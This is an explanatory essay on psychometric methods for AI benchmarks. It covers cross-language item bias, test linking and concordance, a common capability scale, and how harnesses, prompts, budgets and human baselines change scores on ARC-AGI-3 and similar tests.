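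Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0 on the English scale and 0.5 on the German one. The researchers subtract 0.5 from every German difficulty. The carnivore question has a difficulty of 0.8 in English and −0.2 in German, or −0.7 after the adjustment. A model with an ability of 0.8 would then have a 50% chance of answering the English question correctly and an 82% chance of answering the German one correctly, so the researchers would drop or rewrite the question.

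*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applies this kind of test to two translated benchmarks. The study gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. Its anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Of the remaining questions, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the Global MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Where DIF was significant, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by about 38 percentage points.

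These effects are large, but we can't tell from them how far the total scores moved, because Dhar and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, and a question that became easier can offset one that became harder. Rankings of models held up fairly well. When the researchers picked half the questions by their difficulty in one language, that half ranked new models in another language much as the full test did, with a typical correlation of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for Global MMLU. This fits the earlier point that comparing models within a language is safer than comparing languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

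Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, which corresponds to $\lambda$ in the trust example. This property varied much more between languages than difficulty did. A question that separated strong models from weak ones in English often failed to do so in Thai or Telugu. Evaluators who save money by keeping only the most informative English questions may get a poor test in other languages.

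If the translators made every question slightly harder, including the anchors, the adjustment would hide this and the models would seem less able in German. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because a test for DIF finds questions that changed more than the anchors did. Researchers need some other reason to believe that the anchors stayed the same. They might ask bilingual teachers, or choose anchors that consist almost entirely of numbers.

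### Is failed invariance always a problem?

Large international surveys often fail tests of invariance, and researchers disagree about what a failure implies. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that the problem is overstated. They say methodologists treat a failed test as a sure sign that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. They argue that much of the failure is an arithmetic result of countries having different averages on scales with a fixed top and bottom.

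For example, suppose half the people in a country say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions. The correlation between the answers can be anything up to 1. In another country, only 5% say yes to the first question, while half still say yes to the second. Even if everyone in the 5% also says yes to the second question, the correlation can't exceed 0.23. The lower correlation in the second country is therefore no evidence that anyone there misunderstood the questions.

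In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One objection concerns how the questions relate to the concept being measured. In a *reflective* measure, the concept causes the answers. For example, a person's trust in government makes them say yes to several questions, so the answers should correlate. In a *formative* measure, the answers add up to the concept, as the signs in a newborn's Apgar score do, and they need not correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat measures of people's values as formative, but according to Meuleman and colleagues, they don't justify this choice well enough or discuss how much harder it makes checking a measure's validity.

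*Against the Mainstream*, a further response from Welzel's side, says it is challenging the standard method of testing for invariance. It offers a mathematical proof that differences in averages can cause scales with fixed ends to fail such tests.

The arithmetic is right, but "overstated" is too strong a word for what follows from it. It shows that a test can fail for a harmless reason, not that this is usually why tests fail. Researchers can also use models designed for yes-or-no answers. Under item response theory, for example, correlations should shrink when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so researchers don't automatically treat the shrinkage as a change in the question. If the test still fails, they need other evidence, such as interviews in which people explain how they understood the question.

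The dispute applies to AI systems too, because benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. If most models answer nearly every question correctly in English but not in Swahili, the English questions will correlate less with each other, however good the translation is. The distinction between reflective and formative measures also helps evaluators decide which checks to run. Mathematical ability plausibly causes correct answers to many problems, so a mathematics test ought to show a consistent pattern of correlations. The amount of demeaning text, as Wallach and colleagues define it, is a sum of different patterns. A system might compare people with animals without ever calling for violence, so low correlations between the patterns would not count against the measure. Evaluators would do better to check whether annotators in different languages are equally likely to detect each pattern when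 it is present.

### Equating two tests

Educational testers often have to compare scores from different sets of questions. The SAT, a US college admissions test, has new questions at each sitting, but a score of 600 has to mean the same each time. Methods for making such scores comparable are called *linking*. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of the National Research Council's report *Uncommon Measures*, uses the word *equating* only for linking versions of a single test. These versions follow the same plan, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and are used under the same conditions for the same purposes.

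The simplest method matches the average and spread of the scores. Suppose two groups of equal ability take forms X and Y. Scores on X average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and scores on Y average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A score of 75 on X is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so its equivalent on Y is $50 + 1.5 \times 20 = 80$. Another method matches percentiles, so the 90th-percentile score on X corresponds to the 90th-percentile score on Y.

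Anyone can carry out these calculations on any two tests, including a reading test and a mathematics test, so the fact that they produce an answer proves nothing. In 2000, the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed five requirements for equating:

- Both tests measure the same construct.
- They are equally reliable.
- The conversion from X to Y is the exact reverse of the conversion from Y to X.
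- It makes no difference to test-takers which of the two they take.
- The conversion is the same for every subgroup, such as men and women.

Reliability matters because luck affects scores more on a less reliable test. A student who expects to fail should prefer that test, because it gives them a better chance of an undeserved pass.

The third requirement rules out ordinary prediction. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, the best prediction for someone who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on X is only 0.9 standard deviations above average on Y, a score of 68. Predicting back from 68 gives about 65 on X, not the original 75. Such predictions are useful, but they don't make the two scores interchangeable.

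When tests measure similar but not identical things, testers can still publish a table of matching scores, called a *concordance*. The best-known example links the SAT with the ACT, a rival admissions test. Colleges can use it to treat applicants roughly alike whichever test they took, but students can't use it to find out what they would have scored on the other test.

### Why "Uncommon Measures" was pessimistic

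In 1997, President Clinton proposed national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking the tests that US states already used, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this could work. The council's committee concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to report individual students' scores on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of achievement. The committee also said that linking fewer tests would not help much unless the tests were very similar.

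Part of the reason was that two tests of "reading" or "mathematics" could cover different skills. When Virginia changed from one commercial test to another in 1997, the correlation between their mathematics scores was 0.81. The committee took even this high correlation as a sign of real differences in content. A student's score can also be very far from what a link predicts. In a study of four states, the 95% interval for a student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide.

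Links also differed between groups of students. The Anchor Test Study of the 1970s linked eight commercial reading tests and used about 200,000 students to set national norms. It found similar relationships between the tests for boys and girls but not for different racial groups. In North Carolina, researchers had to adjust a link to NAEP by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. A link based on one such group would give biased results for another, and testing more students from the first group would not reduce the bias.

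Some links between tests became inaccurate over time. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state test than on NAEP. Teachers had reason to prepare students for the state test, which had consequences for schools, but no such reason to prepare them for NAEP. A link made before these gains would have overestimated students' later NAEP scores. AI developers have similar reasons to train for the benchmarks customers look at, so a link between a famous benchmark and an obscure one could fail in the same way.

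The committee did not reject all linking. Links often worked better for large groups, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. One study predicted how many Minnesota students would reach the top 10% and the top half internationally in mathematics and science, and came within 2 to 5 percent of the actual results. Whether a link is good enough therefore depends on its intended use.

### A common scale for AI benchmarks

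Evaluators can often compare two AI systems without linking tests, by running both on the same benchmark. This stops working when the systems are several years apart, because a benchmark that separated the models of 2020 may be too easy for today's, and most older models would score zero on a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks statistically instead. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date and reports on a rescaled version of the paper's scale.

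They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. This resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

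Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can be compared through a third that has taken both of theirs. Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 1 for two benchmarks, and the scores are:

| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle model | 73% | 27% |
| New model | Not tested | 50% |

A score of 73% means the middle model's capability is 1 unit above the older benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is 1 unit below the newer one's. The newer benchmark is therefore 2 units harder than the older one, and the new model is 2 units more capable than the old model. The new model should score about 88% on the older benchmark. Without the middle model, we could not tell how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty.

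Ho and colleagues therefore needed many models with scores on several benchmarks. They excluded any model with scores on three or fewer, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so they fixed both with one easy benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4 was rated 1.60 and GPT-5, then among the leading models, 2.65.

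Ho and colleagues checked their results in several ways. The ranking of models broadly matched users' experience. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the estimates explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. This is a fairly mild test, because the estimates were made from the same scores. A harder test used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. The researchers fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the (logarithmic) time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. So the capability estimates also predict results on a rather different kind of test.

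### One number for many abilities

No single number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues agree, and say they chose one number for simplicity. In their results, several Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham analyzed much the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", made up of strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics.

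This also breaks the requirement that a link be the same for every subgroup. Suppose Claude models perform on a coding benchmark as if they were 1 unit more capable than they are overall, and only Claude models have been tested on it. The method will then underestimate the benchmark's difficulty for other models by 1 unit. If another developer's model is tested on that benchmark alone, its estimated capability will be 1 unit too low, which is about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Including its scores on other benchmarks would reduce the error but not remove it.

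The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, because it helps define the estimand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, so a different collection might rank some models differently without either ranking being wrong.

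Some of the scores also came from outside sources that tested different models with different harnesses. The equation has no term for the harness, so if one developer reports scores from an especially good one, the method counts the benefit as part of the model's capability. Ho and colleagues suggest that users apply the method to benchmarks they trust, or give those benchmarks more weight.

This link is closer to what educational testing calls a concordance, which can support broad comparisons. It is not equating, because the benchmarks differ in content, format and reliability, and the link depends partly on which models were tested on which benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so errors of a tenth of a unit would hardly change the estimated improvement over five years. But the top ten models in their data were within about 0.2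 units of one another. Someone choosing between two of those for a programming job would learn more from both models' results on the same coding benchmark.

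## Should every system and every human be tested in the same way?

Evaluators who run two models on the same coding benchmark must still choose a prompt and a harness for each. They can use the same ones for both or look for the ones that suit each model best. Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different quantities.

### Fixed conditions and best performance

Some evaluators want to know how models perform under fixed conditions. Let $S_m(h)$ be the average score that model $m$ would get on a stated population of tasks with setup $h$, which here means the prompt, the harness and the settings. If every model gets the same setup $h_0$, the estimand is

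$$\theta_m = S_m(h_0).$$

Other evaluators want to know the best performance that each model can reach within a stated budget. If $H$ is the collection of setups that the rules allow, $c_m(h)$ is the cost of running model $m$ with setup $h$, and $B$ is the budget, the estimand is

$$\beta_m = \max_{h \in H,\ c_m(h) \le B} S_m(h).$$

Two models may do best with different setups. Giving each model its own setup is then the right way to compare their values of $\beta$, but it would invalidate a comparison of their values of $\theta$.

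A company that only wants to replace the model inside its finished customer-service software needs $\theta$, with that software as $h_0$. A regulator who wants to know what a determined criminal could get out of a model needs $\beta$, because criminals won't stick to a standard prompt.

Evaluators can rarely try every setup that the rules allow, so even a precise score for the best one they tried may be lower than $\beta$. Low scores are hard to interpret because a model that did badly with one setup may do better with another that someone finds later.

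Evaluators have to choose between $\theta$ and $\beta$ before the test, or they can report whichever score they prefer. They also have to state $H$ and $B$ in advance, because allowing more setups or more spending can raise $\beta$ but never lower it.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model playing the same games with different harnesses.

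The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes and choose which ones to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes the conversation when it grows too long, which is called *compaction*.

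Both features help a model remember what it has learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

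ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
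| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the harness changes the score by 36 points at max effort and about 80 points at low effort. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points.

Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that does no private reasoning loses nothing when a harness fails to preserve it. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize runs each test once. For the same reason, the small differences within the adapter column mean little.

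### What each score supports

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because the interface is the same for every provider. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 62.7% is therefore an estimate of $\theta$ and can support a claim that Astra does better than another model on this harness.

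The 99.9% score measures how well Astra does with the memory features its developer built for it. It supports the claim that Astra can learn nearly all of these games efficiently with those features, and it shows that 62.7% was not the limit of what the model could do. But it can't show that Astra is better than a rival tested without its own provider's features.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9%, and news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge gain, but 55 points instead of 92.

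Readers can easily make the same mistake with the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page. In November 2026, it listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column that didn't name the harness.

Other conditions can also differ when systems share a harness. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort, the only level that ARC Prize had time to test. The closest comparison is therefore with Astra's 54.8% at high effort, not its 62.7%. Even then, the two companies may mean different amounts of reasoning by "high".

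A shared interface can also favor one system over another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If it had, the score would still be a fair estimate of how GPT-5.6 Sol performs through that interface, but the comparison with Opus 5 would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

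### When the setup changes the winner

By late 2026, several models had scores from both harnesses, and their ranking depended on the harness. The Standard scores below are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's results, and the adapter scores are from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't name the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but this can't be its Standard score if Faisal's figure is right.

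| | Standard harness | With provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by 11 points on the Standard harness and trails by about 2 points with the adapters. Both rankings can be correct, since one compares $\theta$ and the other compares performance with each provider's features. The adapter scores are also too close to the top of the scale to be much evidence of which model is better. The Standard scores are further apart, but some of that difference may reflect how well each model works with a poor memory, which matters little to customers who will use the model with a good one.

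Outside researchers can raise scores by much more than OpenAI did with its two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% on the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

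ARC Prize had not verified the Schema result. The researchers also reran every game on which the model scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. These extra attempts make the result hard to compare with the other two, although a rerun alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

Harnesses matter outside games too. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Researchers at Robocurve changed the control software so that Astra could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. They kept the same model and the same limit on how many times the software could call it. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the old controls and 10 of 10 with the new ones, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts is a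 small sample, but if the controls made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about 3% of the time.

The wording of a prompt can have similar effects. The two small language models in Li and Ni's experiment switched ranks when the researchers added solved examples. In a larger study, *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues gave 20 language models many paraphrases of the instructions for 39 tasks, and found that the wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. They recommend summarizing the scores differently for different purposes. Someone building a particular product can choose the best wording, so they care about the highest score, while a developer who wants a model to work for everybody cares more about the average over all wordings.

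Even a standard prompt can change. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it announced a new version of its prompt in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt explicitly invites the model to carry information forward with each action. This could easily raise scores on a harness where notes are the main form of memory. Models tested with the old and new prompts have therefore not faced the same conditions, although their scores all come from the "standard" test.

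### Comparing machines with people

The same problem is harder when comparing models with people, because the two can't take exactly the same test. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from the study of language and the mind. Competence is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to spell a word may still mistype it.

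Firestone argues that when a machine and a person perform differently, researchers are often too quick to conclude that they differ in competence. He suggests giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In an earlier experiment, for example, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled image-recognition programs. People would not normally mistake such images for the objects the programs named, but when they had to pick from a list of labels, as a program does, they could often guess which label the program had chosen.

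Andrew Lampinen applied this kind of reasoning to language models in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024). Earlier researchers had tested people and models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". To get the verbs right, a reader has to connect "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", and ignore "cabinets". The models did worse, which seemed to show that they handled such sentences less reliably than people.

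In earlier tests on nested sentences, people had received instructions and training, while large language models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, which was still much less material than the people had received in training. The models then consistently did better than the people had, and they handled sentences nested more deeply than any used to test the people. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

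The two groups still did not have identical tests, because the models had far less training on the task and far more exposure to text. But the new comparison better fits its question, which is how well each group handles these sentences once the task is clear. It can't show whether models and people learn grammar equally efficiently.

People could use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse any failure, since they can always say that the model would have succeeded on a fairer test. Anyone who says this should have to find such a test and show that the success came from the model and not from any help it was given. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a case where this matters. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the competence in the known game apparently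 came from the people who built the harness.

### What counts as the human score?

ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems exactly the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information. Neither gets any information about the rules, but other conditions differ. People can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while models on the Standard harness can rely only on the notes they chose to keep. However, the people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad. People also see each game as a colored picture, while models get it as text. The adapter makes the memory conditions more alike, but it doesn't make the tests identical.

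The human score also depends on which people the evaluators choose. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the human baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

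These baselines can give very different results, because the score on a level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 20 actions, the median player needs 40, and a model also needs 40. The model scores 25% against the second-best player and 100% against the median one. Scores based on different baselines are not comparable, even if both reports call the baseline "human".

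People who give up don't count toward the median. If the slowest players tend to quit, the median makes people look faster than they are. Evaluators could avoid this by also reporting how many people finished.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that somebody can solve each one, but this is easy to misread as saying that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester scored only 48% on the benchmark's scale. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, since its own model had just scored 38.3%, but its estimate is compatible with ARC Prize's claim. Most people use more actions than the baseline, and the scoring formula squares the penalty for the extra actions.

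At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median baseline on 96% of levels. This is evidence of how much trial and error Astra needs, but not of its cost or speed, because thinking doesn't count as an action. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. If the hidden test set still had the 55 games it had when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

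Weak human baselines are common in AI evaluation. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in their design. They recommend that researchers choose participants and testing methods more carefully, and report both. A claim that a model is "better than humans" needs this information because untrained volunteers, paid experts and the best of ten players are different populations, so their average scores are different quantities.

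### Can a tester favor one system?

One objection to tailored setups is that they let a tester favor one system. An evaluator could spend months improving one model's harness and an afternoon on its rival's, then call both results "best performance". The rival's score would be further below its $\beta$ than the first model's, so the comparison would be biased even if every number were reported accurately.

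Li and Ni's experiment showed that even a shared setup can favor one model, so both approaches need rules that evaluators can't change after seeing the results.

Testers should set rules for what kind of help is allowed. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder's readers that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers. Settings will then differ between providers, which he considers acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". This rule would allow the adapter but exclude the harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

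Evaluators can also separate the tasks they use for tailoring from the tasks they use for scoring. In the robot benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, Artificial Analysis let each of nine models practice every task five times, develop strategies and save instructions for itself. It then tested the models in scenes with different layouts and lighting. Each model had its own instructions, but all had the same amount of practice, and none could rely on memorized answers. A model that writes better instructions gets a higher score, which is fair if the evaluators want to know what each model can achieve after five practice runs.

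Equal budgets are hard to set. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each run on the hidden games at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, Astra might have scored lower on both harnesses, and the gap between them might have changed. The Standard runs were more expensive at every effort level, so identical setups don't produce equal spending either.

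What a dollar budget buys also depends on prices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, so the same $10,000 buys 25% more tokens. A dollar budget suits a customer who wants the best result for the money, but a researcher who wants to know which model makes better use of its reasoning might limit tokens instead. For best-performance comparisons, the budget should also cover the work of finding a good setup. One way is to let each developer submit a setup for its own model, with the same limit on time and spending, since developers have the strongest reason to make their own model do well.

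ARC Prize says it will now report Standard and adapter results with clear labels. Publishing both scores protects readers from many of the remaining problems. If one model leads on both, readers don't need to worry much about which harness is fairer. If the order changes, as it did for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, they can see that the ranking depends on the test conditions.

However, the labels have to cover more than the harness. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI ran Astra at its extra-high effort setting, while Fable was at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

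Readers who know this can work out how much the missing tasks might matter. If Fable had averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score to about 54%, not enough to erase the lead. If it had averaged 20%, full marks would have raised its score to about 26%, and it would have finished slightly ahead.
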